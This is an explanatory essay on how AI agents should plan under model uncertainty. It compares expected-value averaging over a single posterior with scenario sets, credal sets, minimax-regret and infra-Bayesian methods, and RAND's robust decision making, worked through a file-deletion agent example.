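# Should AI systems plan against a set of scenarios or a single world model?

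## Averaging over models or keeping them apart

Planning under model uncertainty means choosing what to do when several models of the world fit the evidence. An AI agent faces this problem whenever the success of an action depends on something the agent cannot check beforehand. The agent can weight each model by its probability and take the action with the best average result, or it can keep the models apart and look for an action that works acceptably under each of them. Economists, statisticians and control engineers debated this choice for decades before it arose for AI agents, and most of the tools for making it come from their work.

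The accounts in question are world models, a term that World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) calls one of the most overloaded in AI. Video generators, physics engines and robot controllers all go by the name. The phrase goes back to Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that a mind thinks by trying things out on a miniature copy of the world. A planner needs something narrower, a model that predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will get after each action. The reward is a number for how good the result is by the designer's standards.

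### An agent clearing storage

Suppose a company tells an agent to free up storage, and the agent finds a large folder of old files. It can delete them, move them to a cheaper but slower archive, or ask a person. How good each action is depends on something the agent cannot see. The files may be unused, someone may need a few of them soon, or they may be under legal hold, a duty to preserve documents for a lawsuit. Each possibility amounts to a small world model, because it predicts what follows from each action.

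| | Files unused | Some needed soon | Legal hold | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 100 | −200 | −400 | 83 |
| Archive | 80 | 60 | −20 | 78.2 |
| Ask a person | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Posterior probability | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | |

The units are arbitrary. Asking earns 30 in every column because it costs somebody's time and delays the job, but loses nothing.

The bottom row comes from updating on evidence. An agent starts with a prior, the probabilities it gives its world models before it sees the evidence. Suppose these are 0.76 that the files are unused, 0.16 that someone needs them soon, and 0.08 that they are under legal hold. The agent then learns that nobody has opened the folder for ninety days. Suppose unused files would always show that pattern, files that someone needs soon would show it one time in five, and files under legal hold one time in ten. Bayes' rule multiplies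 each prior by the matching figure, giving 0.76, 0.032 and 0.008, and then divides each product by their total, 0.8, so that the results sum to one. The results, 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, are called the posterior.

The expected value of an action is the sum of its payoffs in each model, weighted by the probability of that model. Deletion has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 + 0.04 × (−200) + 0.01 × (−400) = 83, compared with 78.2 for archiving and 30 for asking. An averaging planner, meaning an agent that maximizes expected value under a single posterior, therefore deletes the files.

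### What the dispute is about

A posterior already contains many models, so it is wrong to describe the choice as one model against many. *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models* (2026) follows the usual engineering approach. It approximates the posterior with an ensemble of K complete world models and takes a plain average over them. An agent that does this is an averaging planner, however large K is.

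The disagreement is about how the agent makes its final choice. An averaging planner reduces each row of the table to a weighted average and compares the averages. The alternative is to consider every number in the row when choosing. The columns then form a scenario set, an explicit collection of plausible world models that the planner keeps separate. There is a long argument about whether a single posterior is good enough to justify averaging, mostly over where the probabilities come from.

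Averaging also differs from acting on a best guess. An agent that planned only for the most probable column would score deletion at 100 and never consider a lawsuit. *DriveMind* (2026), on autonomous driving, criticizes planners that settle on one interpretation of a road scene, because if the interpretation is wrong, the car has already acted on it and recovery may be hard. It proposes a weighted set of K interpretations, written in ordinary language, that approximates the posterior. This avoids the best-guess problem, and an averaging planner can adopt it without changing how it chooses.

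Averaging can go wrong if an agent blends the hypotheses themselves instead of averaging their payoffs. Suppose a mug is either in the cupboard or on the desk, with even odds. An agent that treats these as two independent facts, each 50 percent likely, will put 25 percent on the mug being in both places and 25 percent on its being in neither. *LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a language agent built to avoid this error. Its memory has one shared part for evidence that bears on every hypothesis and a separate, weighted part for each competing hypothesis, and the component that picks actions receives each hypothesis separately. On ScienceWorld, a text-based benchmark of science tasks, the agent succeeded 83.5 percent of the time, against 61.5 percent for the best rival tuned for the same benchmark. This is decent evidence for keeping hypotheses distinct in memory, but it doesn't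 bear on whether to maximize an average, since the agent learned its actions by imitating expert ones. A correct averaging planner also keeps the hypotheses distinct, because it works out the payoff in each model separately and averages only the payoffs.

### Risk, deep uncertainty and misspecification

Whether the averages deserve trust depends on the kind of uncertainty behind them. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) uses a classification from the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Massimo Marinacci. Under risk, the decision maker has one fully specified probability distribution but doesn't know the outcome. Under ambiguity, the decision maker has several candidate distributions, one of which is right, but doesn't know which one. Under misspecification, the right distribution may not be among the candidates.

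The standard illustration of ambiguity is Daniel Ellsberg's urn from 1961. It holds ninety balls, of which thirty are red and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A bet on red involves only risk, because its probability is known to be one third. The probability of black is somewhere between zero and two thirds. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No single probability distribution fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be likelier than black and the second requires black to be likelier than red. Formenti thinks such preferences are defensible, at least when the stakes are high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) also reports a less favorable explanation, that people suspect whoever offers the bet has some advantage over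 them, and mentions experiments in which the pattern was less common than its fame suggests.

Outside urn examples, people call uncertainty "deep", or "Knightian" after the economist Frank Knight, when there are no good grounds for a single probability distribution. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research institute RAND, defines deep uncertainty slightly more widely, as covering cases in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right models, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes.

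The storage agent has a small case of it. Where did the "one time in ten" for legal holds come from? Probably nobody at the company has counted how often lawyers open the folders they have frozen. If such folders sit untouched half the time, the same calculation puts the probability of a legal hold at 4.8 percent instead of 1 percent. The expected value of deletion drops to 64.4, archiving stands at 74.4, and the averaging planner archives. So a guess about lawyers' habits settles what happens to the files. (A committed Bayesian would answer by putting a probability on the habits too.)

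Misspecification is worse than ambiguity because the table has no column for what is actually the case. For example, the folder might feed a payroll script that runs once a year. The table doesn't predict what deleting the folder would do then, and reweighting its three columns wouldn't reveal it. Under ambiguity, the decision maker can expect that enough evidence would single out one of the candidates, but Formenti explains that this expectation no longer holds under misspecification. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) compares the correct model to the phoenix in an old opera libretto, which everyone says exists but nobody can locate.

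### Three kinds of set

People who agree that models should be kept apart can still mean different things by "a set", and each meaning requires the designer to supply different inputs.

The simplest option is a finite list of whole futures, like the three columns of the table. Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio used six prominent climate models as their list in a 2021 study of climate policy. A list needs no probabilities, and anyone can read it and object to it. Its weakness is that it may leave out possibilities that matter. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) raises this objection to the climate study, arguing that there is no justification for thinking any of the six models is correct, and that perhaps no model proposed so far is fully accurate.

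A designer can instead use an ambiguity set, which contains every distribution within a chosen distance of one estimated distribution. For the storage agent, suppose the designer lets up to three percentage points of probability move between columns. The set then includes 0.92, 0.04 and 0.04, under which deletion is worth 68 and archiving 75.2. The designer doesn't have to think up a story about lawyers to build this set, but does have to choose its radius and a measure of distance. Under relative entropy, the most common measure in this literature, any distribution that gives positive probability to an event the estimate rules out is infinitely far from the estimate. A set built this way therefore guards against wrong weights on the possibilities in the estimate, but never against an event to which the estimate gave zero probability, however large the radius.

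The remaining object is a credal set, a closed set of probability distributions used in place of a single one. The set is also convex, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which credits the term to the philosopher Isaac Levi, suggests imagining a committee in which each member holds a complete set of probabilities and updates it separately by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives. On the storage committee, one member thinks folders under legal hold sit untouched one time in ten, another thinks half the time, and the rest fall in between. After the ninety-day evidence, their probabilities for a legal hold run from 1 to 4.8 percent, and their expected values for deletion run from 83 down to 64.4, so some members would delete and others would archive. *A Minimal κ–τ Logic for Risk-Sensitive Abduction* (2026) points out that replacing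 one prior with many enlarges the state of belief but does not supply a decision rule, so the agent still needs one, such as judging each action by its worst case or something milder. If the committee has only one member, the agent is an ordinary averaging planner.

These objects overlap mathematically. A region around an estimate is a credal set if it is closed and convex, and a finite list becomes one if the designer allows every possible weighting of its entries. But the difference in practice is large. Across every weighting of the three columns, the lowest expected value of deletion is −400, its lowest entry, because an average cannot fall below its smallest term. With the same payoffs, the lowest expected value across the committee above is 64.4, because the designer kept more information about the probabilities.

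A planner can also combine them. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues start with a set of "structured" models, which have a scientific reason behind them, and add "unstructured" models, which don't. An unstructured model counts less the farther it is from the structured ones.

### How present agents predict consequences

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen Team, is a good example of the world models agents now use. It is a language model that the team trained on more than ten million recorded interactions to predict what an agent will see next, given the history and the agent's latest action. If the agent types a command, the model writes what the terminal would print. It covers seven kinds of environment, including web search, software engineering and Android phones. Other agents can train inside it as a simulator, or a single model can learn both to act and to predict an action's consequences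 before taking it. The share of these predictions that were correct rose from 69.9 to 78.3 percent after the training.

The team credits the agent's better task scores to these better predictions, but that conclusion may be premature. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller model on household tasks in a text environment and deliberately gave it the wrong observations to predict. After training, 27 percent of its predictions were correct, compared with 46 percent for an untrained model. Yet its success rate on a single attempt rose from 11 to 35 percent, close to the 37 percent achieved by training on the right observations. Most of the gain in that experiment therefore came from something other than accurate prediction.

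These systems usually produce one future at a time, which matters more for the choice between averaging over models and keeping them apart. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) describes the common design as generating a single next observation, although the real environment has a distribution over possible observations. Asked about the storage folder, such a model would most likely write a message confirming the deletion and the space it freed. Running it again may give a different message, but the difference comes from chance within one model and need not reflect uncertainty about whether the model is right. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes that uncertainty from randomness in the environment.

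Agents have not always made good use of even a single predicted future. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents an optional simulator. Some agents called it in fewer than 1 percent of cases, and agents misused about 15 percent of the predictions they got. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so these rates are probably out of date. Bad predictions can also hurt any planner that relies on them. In a small planning task in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), looking ahead with a language model's predictions scored 0.0, while a simple rule that used no model scored 5.0 and looking ahead with a verified program scored 7.5. Some of the language model's replies were unreadable and were counted as "nothing happens", which makes the comparison slightly less reliable.

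Newer systems simulate much more. In *Memphis* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol simulates everything outside the agent under test, including workers, shops, traffic and a list of external setbacks. A designer could run a simulator like that many times under different assumptions, but would still have to decide whether to average the results or keep them separate.

### What to test for

Either kind of planner can be tested for conservatism, corrigibility and exploitability. Conservatism is how much reward the agent gives up by avoiding novel or risky actions. For example, a storage agent that asked a person about every folder would collect 30 where deletion would nearly always have earned 100. Corrigibility is whether the agent tolerates or assists human attempts to correct it or shut it down, such as when an administrator halts a deletion halfway through. Exploitability is how much another party can take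 advantage of the agent by knowing how it decides. For example, an employee might keep a private film collection on the company's servers by naming the folder "litigation".

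## Deciding whether a single posterior is enough

### The case for averaging

The main argument for acting on a single posterior comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In 1954 he listed conditions that an agent's preferences among actions ought to meet. One is that the preferences rank every pair of actions and never run in a circle. Another is the sure-thing principle: if two actions have the same result in some situation, that result shouldn't affect the choice between them. Savage proved that an agent who meets all his conditions behaves as if it had one probability distribution and maximized expected utility under it. A designer who rejects averaging therefore has to say which condition the agent will break. (People who make the usual choices with Ellsberg's urn break the sure-thing principle, because the two pairs of bets differ only in what a yellow ball pays.)

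The economists Hansen and Sargent point out that this result undermined Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, and removed from consideration the possibility that the agent's model is misspecified. But Savage limited his own claim. Lanzani (2025) recounts in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* that Savage recommended reducing the "large world" to a small one in which Bayesian updating works well, while remembering that the small one is incomplete. His conditions are persuasive for the storage agent's three-column table, but less so for a company with a forgotten payroll script.

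Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, from the 1940s, also supports averaging. A plan is admissible if no other plan does at least as well in every model and better in at least one. Wald proved that, under conditions met by any finite list of models and actions, every admissible plan is best under some prior. Suppose the storage agent could also compress the files, for payoffs of 50, 40 and 0 in the three columns. No single action beats compressing in all three columns, since archiving does worse under legal hold and asking does worse in the other two. But a coin flip between archiving and asking averages 55, 45 and 5, which is better in every column. Compressing is therefore inadmissible, and no prior makes it the best choice.

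This supports averaging less than it seems to. Deleting, archiving and asking are each best under some prior, so even an agent that asks about every folder meets Wald's criterion. The theorem doesn't identify the right prior or require anyone to believe the prior under which a choice is best.

A Bayesian can reply that ignorance can be represented by a prior too, usually one that spreads probability evenly over whatever is unknown. Suppose the company knows only that between 5 and 50 percent of folders under legal hold sit untouched for ninety days. Spreading probability evenly over that range gives an average of 27.5 percent, so the agent archives, which is worth 76.5 against 74.7 for deleting. But the company could equally spread probability evenly over how often lawyers open a folder. If they open it at random times and at a steady rate, the same range corresponds to an average of about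 0.7 to 3 openings in ninety days. An even spread over those rates gives an average untouched share of 19.5 percent, so the agent deletes, which is worth 78.4 against 77.3 for archiving. Both priors are reasonable ways to express ignorance, yet they lead to different actions. The Bayesian may fairly answer that the company surely knows something about legal departments and should use it, but then the probabilities come from that knowledge rather than from ignorance.

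### The least favorable prior

A worst-case plan can also be the best plan under some prior. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, set this up as a game. The agent picks a policy π, a rule for choosing actions given what it has observed so far. An imaginary opponent, "nature", picks the prior β from which the true model is drawn. Neither sees the other's choice. If U(π, β) is the agent's expected total reward, then for a finite set of models with finitely many states, actions and time steps,

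max over π of min over β of U(π, β) = min over β of max over π of U(π, β).

The left side is the best guarantee a worst-case planner can get. The right side is the best expected result an averaging planner can get under the least favorable prior, the one that makes this result lowest. Because the two are equal, the worst-case plan is also optimal under that prior. The proof relies on letting the agent randomize, and the authors conjecture that the equality generally fails without randomization.

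They mostly apply the idea to regret, the shortfall from the best plan for the true model. With plain reward, nature could choose a world in which every reward is zero. Subtracting each entry in the storage agent's payoff table from the best entry in its column gives the agent's regrets.

| | Files unused | Some needed soon | Legal hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0 | 260 | 430 |
| Archive | 20 | 0 | 50 |
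| Ask a person | 70 | 30 | 0 |

The largest regret is 50 for archiving and 70 for asking. An agent that archives with probability 0.7 and asks with probability 0.3 reduces its largest expected regret to 35. The corresponding least favorable prior assigns probability 0.5 each to "unused" and "legal hold" and zero to the middle column. Under this prior, archiving and asking each have an expected regret of 35.

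Because of the tie, an averaging planner with this prior has no reason to mix. It might always ask, which would leave it open to a regret of 70. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that a best reply to the least favorable prior isn't necessarily the best plan for the worst case.

The larger difference is that the even odds aren't an estimate. Based on the evidence, the probability of a legal hold was 1 percent. If the loss from archiving a folder under legal hold were 70 instead of 20, the least favorable probability of a hold would drop from one half to one third, although nobody had learned anything new about the folder. Kleine Buening and colleagues found the same dependence in problems where an agent chooses repeatedly between slot machines with unknown odds. The least favorable prior changed with the number of machines and with how much the agent valued later rewards, which shouldn't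 affect a belief about the odds. So a designer can't store one least favorable prior in an agent and reuse it, since each new task or reward needs its own. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality (2024)* describes the same prior as a move by the environment, which is a better way to think of it than as a belief.

The plans performed well in tests. On five sets of sixteen small random worlds, the minimax-regret policy had much lower worst-case regret than the best policy for a uniform prior. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the policy is designed to minimize worst-case regret. A more informative test used an infinite family of worlds, where the method isn't guaranteed to find the true solution. Across six priors, the approximate minimax policy was still the most robust of the three policies the team compared.

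### When none of the models is right

So far the true model has been among the candidates. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what the posterior does when it isn't, and gave an example in which the posterior never settles. More often it does settle, but on candidates that are wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed that under suitable conditions the posterior concentrates on the candidates nearest the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence (relative entropy), which measures how much worse a model predicts the data, on average, than the true distribution would.

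Suppose an agent runs a deployment script and considers two possible failure rates, 1 percent and 20 percent, equally likely at the start. The true rate is 5 percent. Each failure multiplies the odds in favor of 20 percent by 20, and each success multiplies the odds in favor of 1 percent by 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24. After 200 runs the expected log odds in favor of 1 percent are

200 × [0.05 × ln(0.01/0.20) + 0.95 × ln(0.99/0.80)] ≈ 10.5,

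which corresponds to odds of about 37,000 to 1. The agent is now nearly certain of a failure rate five times too low. (With bad luck it gets the opposite error. About one time in eight there are fourteen or more failures, and the posterior favors 20 percent.)

If each success earns 1 and each failure loses 30, the agent expects to gain 0.69 per run, but it actually loses 0.55 on average. More data would only make it more confident. Yet the data are strong evidence against a 1 percent rate, at which ten or more failures in 200 runs would happen about once in 25,000 tries. The posterior doesn't reflect this because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other, and 20 percent fits even worse.

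Lanzani gives an example in which choosing the better-fitting model still leads to losses. An agent believes that a coin lands heads either 90 or 40 percent of the time, but the true rate is 60 percent. The nearer candidate is 40 percent, so the agent ends up betting on tails and losing an average of 0.2 per flip, when it could have lost nothing by not betting.

### How learned world models go wrong

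The world models that robots use have errors of this lasting kind. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fed recorded movements of real robots and human hands to seven world models and compared the video each model generated with what really happened. The recordings included many failed attempts. In one, the gripper misses a piece of fruit, but a model's video shows a successful grasp.

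All seven models tracked the arm or hand better than the object it was handling. Cosmos 3, for example, scored 89.4 out of 100 for the position of the robot arm and 45.4 for the position of the object. The object errors matter because task success usually depends on the object's position. Accuracy also fell as the videos got longer. On one robot, Cosmos 3's overall score dropped from 54.0 for the first thirty seconds to 26.6 for the whole episode of about two minutes, while the best model, GE-Sim 2.0, dropped from 73.9 to 63.3.

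The outcome score in *WorldOracle* penalizes false successes and false failures alike, so it doesn't show which kind of error is more common. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that fails to lift a milk carton, while the model shows it lifting the carton cleanly. The paper attributes this error to the model having seen mostly successes in training. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured the direction of the errors. On one set of simulated tasks, a released model rated 79 percent of verified failures as likely successes. On another set it did so for only 2.5 percent, but it also rated 99.7 percent of the *successes* as likely failures. In both cases it could barely tell successes from failures. The errors are therefore systematic, but their direction depends on the task, so a designer can't fix them by making every prediction slightly more pessimistic.

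Averaging over several such models probably won't help much if they all learned from the same successful demonstrations, because they will tend to share the error and their agreement will look like confidence.

### Bayesian repairs

The obvious fix is a richer set of models. Adding 5 percent to the list solves the deployment example, and so does a prior spread evenly over every rate from 0 to 100 percent, which after ten failures in 200 runs predicts a failure rate of 5.4 percent. But a set can include every value of one parameter and still leave out a pattern that matters. Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes an agent that allows for every possible bias of a coin but assumes that the flips are independent. The coin in fact gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, doubling each time. The agent never learns this pattern.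 At the end of each long run, it gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that just came up, even though the next run will consist entirely of the other side.

Gelb argues that the gap can't be closed in general, because an agent can't hold a perfect model of a world that contains the agent. In practice, ordinary complexity is enough to prevent a perfect model, but better data can still narrow the gap. Xu and colleagues retrained a robot's world model on altered actions whose results they had checked. On the tasks that supplied the new data, the share of failures that the model rated as likely successes fell from 80 to 30 percent. However, the share of successful actions that it wrongly flagged as failures rose from 31 to 38 percent.

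Another repair is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", with some weight in the prior. Suppose the catch-all for the deployment script gets a weight of 1 percent and treats every number of failures from 0 to 200 as equally likely. Ten failures are so unlikely at a 1 percent failure rate that the catch-all ends up ahead by about 3 to 1, and the agent detects its mistake. This worked only because the designer knew in advance that the surprise would be in the number of failures. A catch-all for the storage agent would need payoffs for deleting, archiving and asking when "something else" is going on, and nobody can specify those payoffs.

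Tempered updating makes the agent learn more slowly by raising each likelihood to a power below one. With a power of 0.1, the 37,000 to 1 odds shrink to about 3 to 1. This gives someone more time to notice a problem, but the odds still favor the wrong model, and after 2,000 runs they would be back at 37,000 to 1.

### Averaging over sets

In infra-Bayesianism, which grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research agenda, the agent still has a prior, but over sets of probability distributions rather than single distributions. Diffractor and Kosoy, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, start from the problem that the real world is too complex to be among an agent's hypotheses. They propose that the agent learn properties of the world instead. For example, an agent can learn and use the property that every other bit in a stream is 0, even if the remaining bits follow no pattern it could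 ever work out. The corresponding hypothesis is a credal set containing every distribution with that property.

The agent scores a plan under each hypothesis by its lowest expected reward across the set, and then averages these scores using its weights on the hypotheses. If each set has one member, this is ordinary averaging. If there is only one hypothesis, it is worst-case planning. (The full theory carries some extra bookkeeping so that updating on evidence doesn't lead the agent to reverse its own earlier plans.)

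The storage agent could put 95 percent of the weight on the earlier posterior and 5 percent on a hypothesis that allows any of the three columns and assigns them no probabilities. Deleting then scores 0.95 × 83 + 0.05 × (−400) = 58.9, archiving scores 73.3, and asking scores 30, so the agent archives. An averaging planner would have deleted the files, and a worst-case planner given only the three columns would have asked.

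An agent like this wouldn't become obsessed with disasters it can't prevent, because a hypothesis under which every action scores the same has no effect on its choice. Suppose the 5 percent went to a fire that destroys the server room tonight and loses 1,000 points whatever the agent does. Every score would fall by the same 50 points, so the ranking wouldn't change. A disaster that leaves small differences between actions has a small effect. A commenter on Diffractor and Vanessa's post raised the case of a meteor that might crash through the ceiling at any moment. With 5 percent on the meteor, the agent might call its parents, but it wouldn't drop everything to say goodbye.

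But the answer depends on how the designer divides up the hypotheses. If "meteor" and "no meteor" are in the same set, the agent plans only for the meteor and does spend its time saying goodbye. A designer who foresees this can prevent it by adding a hypothesis, learnable from evidence, that caps the meteor's probability.

Gelb gives another reason to want sets, involving an opponent named Omega who predicts people well. Omega picks one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. The player may bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. The bet looks slightly favorable, but the player has only a one in four chance of being right on both questions. Omega can therefore find a question the player will get wrong three times out of four, for an average loss of about 48 cents. An agent whose set includes every way Omega might choose would refuse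 to bet. A Bayesian can refuse too, by giving enough weight to the possibility that Omega's choice of question depends on which answers are wrong. Gelb regards this as an odd belief about causes, but it seems sensible when the opponent is known for predicting people.

The framework makes misspecification less likely but doesn't rule it out. Its guarantees are lower bounds on expected reward, and they hold only if the true world belongs to one of the sets. A looser set is more likely to contain the true world, but its worst case is also worse, so the guaranteed reward is lower. Researchers have begun to use bandit experiments to measure how much reward is lost to this caution.

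### Concern that fades when a model predicts well

Lanzani lets the track record decide how cautious the agent should be. His agent has a posterior over models q but suspects that all of them are wrong. To score an action under one model, it considers every alternative distribution p and takes the lowest value of

expected payoff under p + (1/λ) × R(p‖q),

where R is the relative entropy between p and q. It then averages these scores over the posterior. The second term makes distant alternatives count for less. When λ is close to zero only the model itself matters, and the agent is an averaging planner. As λ grows, the agent comes closer to planning for the worst distribution that its models don't rule out.

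Making λ depend on the evidence is new. λ is the average log-likelihood ratio divided by a constant c. The average measures how much better a flexible fit explains each past observation than the agent's best model does. If one of the models is right, this average shrinks to zero, and so does the agent's caution. In the deployment example, the average stays near 0.041 per run forever, because 1 percent is the wrong answer. With c = 0.5, the agent values another run at −0.37 and stops, whereas the averaging planner valued it at +0.69. But with c = 1, the agent values the run at +0.38 and continues to lose money.

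So the choice of c matters, but Lanzani gives no universal value for it. He proves that, for each problem of a certain kind, some c gives the agent two good properties. In the long run it earns at least roughly what it could have guaranteed itself, and it does nearly as well as the best action if its models are nearly right. Ordinary averaging lacks the first property, and permanent worst-case planning lacks the second. The proof requires that the same model fit best whatever the agent does, which excludes many problems in which the agent learns about an action only by trying it. The agent may also cycle between cautious and bold actions. When its models explain the results of a cautious action well, its concern falls and it tries something bolder. The models then fail, and it retreats. Lanzani uses this to explain cycles in monetary policy, but a company might not want it in a deployment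 system.

### When one posterior will do

A designer can reasonably rely on a single posterior when all of these hold:

- The best model predicts new data about as well as a flexible fit with no theory behind it. A 1 percent failure rate doesn't pass after ten failures in 200 runs.
- The choice is the same under every prior that informed people would defend. The storage agent deletes if lawyers leave fewer than about 23 percent of frozen folders untouched and archives if they leave more, so it needs a better estimate or another method.
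- Someone has checked the model's predictions for actions that failed as well as for actions that worked, over plans as long as those the agent will make.
- The agent can survive its mistakes and learn from them. A failed deployment shows up in the logs and someone can repeat it, but deleted legal files may be gone for good.
- Nobody is choosing the agent's problems by predicting its answers.

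## Finding the scenarios that could defeat a plan

If a problem doesn't meet those conditions, the agent needs a set of scenarios, and someone has to choose them. One method is robust decision making (RDM), which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper, Steven Bankes and colleagues developed at RAND. Analysts start with a plan, often the one an organization already has, and search for the conditions under which it would fail, rather than imagining interesting futures first and then looking for a plan that suits them.

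### One plan, two hundred futures

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how this worked for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California. In 2005 the agency wrote a 25-year plan that relied on 75 percent more groundwater and 600 percent more recycled water. The plan did not account for climate change, so in 2007 RAND helped the agency review it.

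In workshops, the agency's managers and constituents discussed their goals, their options and what they were unsure about. The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the best estimate. RAND then ran the plan through a computer model 200 times (other RDM studies use thousands of runs), each time with different assumptions about the climate, the price of imported water and the agency's ability to carry out the plan.

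The plan failed in about 120 runs. Six uncertain quantities varied between runs, but only a combination of three led to high costs: at least 10 percent less rain and snow, at least 3 percent less of it soaking into the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imports than the agency expected. If any of the three was absent, the plan generally did reasonably well.

The agency used this information to revise the plan and compare alternatives. One version kept the same early actions but added a check every five years, with corrective action if supply fell too far short of demand. It failed in about 30 runs. The agency chose a version that also improved recycling and the storage of surplus water for dry years, which failed in 25. Making every proposed improvement at once would have removed almost all the failures but been harder to carry out.

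The runs cover a range of assumptions without weighting each one by how likely it is, so 25 failures in 200 runs don't mean a 12.5 percent chance of failure.

### Describing the failures

Nobody can read through thousands of failed runs, so RDM includes a step called scenario discovery, which looks for a short description that fits most of them. The usual algorithm is the patient rule induction method (PRIM). It begins with a box containing every run and repeatedly shaves a slice off one side, so that failures make up a growing share of what remains. Two measures describe the resulting box:

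density = failing runs in the box ÷ all runs in the box

coverage = failing runs in the box ÷ all failing runs

Lempert (2012), in *Scenarios that illuminate vulnerabilities and robust responses*, gives figures from a study of American energy research. The analysts estimated what it would cost the US economy to hold greenhouse gases at 550 parts per million, depending on how well eight groups of technology perform. Nuclear power had three possible levels of performance and the other seven groups had two each, which makes 3 × 2⁷ = 384 runs. PRIM offered three descriptions of the high-cost runs. (Lempert reports the percentages, and the counts follow from them.)

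| Technologies that lag | Runs in the box | High-cost runs in the box | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon capture | 192 | 77 | 40% | 100% |
| Carbon capture and transport | 96 | 62 | 65% | 81% |
| Carbon capture, transport and buildings | 48 | 45 | 94% | 58% |

The smallest box contains almost nothing but failures, though it misses 32 of the 77, while the largest contains all 77 but consists mostly of runs that are not failures. Lempert adds a third criterion, how easily people can understand the description, and leaves the choice of box to whoever will use it. He illustrates the middle box, which is simple to explain. If carbon capture and transport technology both lag, meeting the target could be unacceptably expensive whatever happens to solar, wind and nuclear power. The study involved no federal decision makers and varied only the technologies, so it is better as a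 demonstration of the method than as advice on what to fund.

### Which beliefs would change the choice

In an ordinary analysis, people agree on the probabilities and then work out the best action. RDM lets them postpone that agreement by starting with a proposed plan and asking what they would have to believe for it to be the wrong one.

The storage agent can do this with its payoff table. Let *p* be the chance that someone needs some of the files soon and *h* the chance of a legal hold, so that the files are unused with probability 1 − *p* − *h*. Deleting is then worth 100 − 300*p* − 500*h*, and archiving is worth 80 − 20*p* − 100*h*. Archiving is better whenever

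14*p* + 20*h* > 1.

With the probability of a legal hold fixed at 1 percent, archiving beats deleting once the chance that the files are needed soon exceeds about 5.7 percent. The agent estimated that chance at 4 percent, so its decision to delete rests on a fairly small margin. But the company now has a much easier question to answer, because it only has to judge whether the chance might be above 5.7 percent and doesn't have to decide between 3 and 4 percent.

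This still requires probabilities, and sometimes the best estimate is close to the switching point. In an earlier round of the Inland Empire work, which counted water shortages instead of costs, the agency had reason to invest in more efficiency if a certain dry scenario was more than 25 percent likely. According to Lempert, the best estimate was 30 percent. The analysts concluded that none of the plans being considered was robust and helped the managers design plans that would adapt to later observations.

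The storage agent could also revise its plan. Suppose it deletes the folder but keeps a recoverable copy for thirty days, with payoffs of 95 if the files are unused, 40 if someone needs them soon and −200 if they are under legal hold. With a 1 percent chance of a hold, archiving is now better only if the chance that someone needs the files soon exceeds 37 percent. The revised plan is vulnerable to a legal hold instead. If the chance that someone needs the files soon is 4 percent again, archiving is better once the chance of a hold exceeds about 7 percent, so the agent should next look for a list of current lawsuits.

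A careful averaging planner would run the same check on its own posterior. RDM also varies many assumptions together and uses the failures to design a better plan.

### When an agent runs the procedure alone

In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) describes the method as a way to support deliberation among people. In the Inland Empire study, people decided what counted as failure, which options to consider and how much difficulty they would accept to avoid a bad future. An agent clearing storage overnight would have to make these decisions itself. It would also write the scenarios, discard the poor ones and judge the plan against the rest. If it overlooked something while writing the scenarios, it would probably overlook it again while judging the plan.

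There is still little evidence on how well language models can find the scenarios that could defeat a plan, and most of it covers only part of the task. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty*, had ChatGPT 5.2 Instant turn verbal descriptions of planning problems into simulators that standard robust decision making (RDM) software can run. In one problem, about a wind-power producer bidding in an electricity market, the model identified all eight of the deep uncertainties on the researchers' list when given a full description, but none when given a brief one, until the researchers supplied more detail. It did suggest that quantities the researchers had treated as constants might change over the long term. The researchers had it correct this because they were testing whether its output matched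 a known description, but the suggestion might have been the most useful part for someone trying to find out what could defeat a plan.

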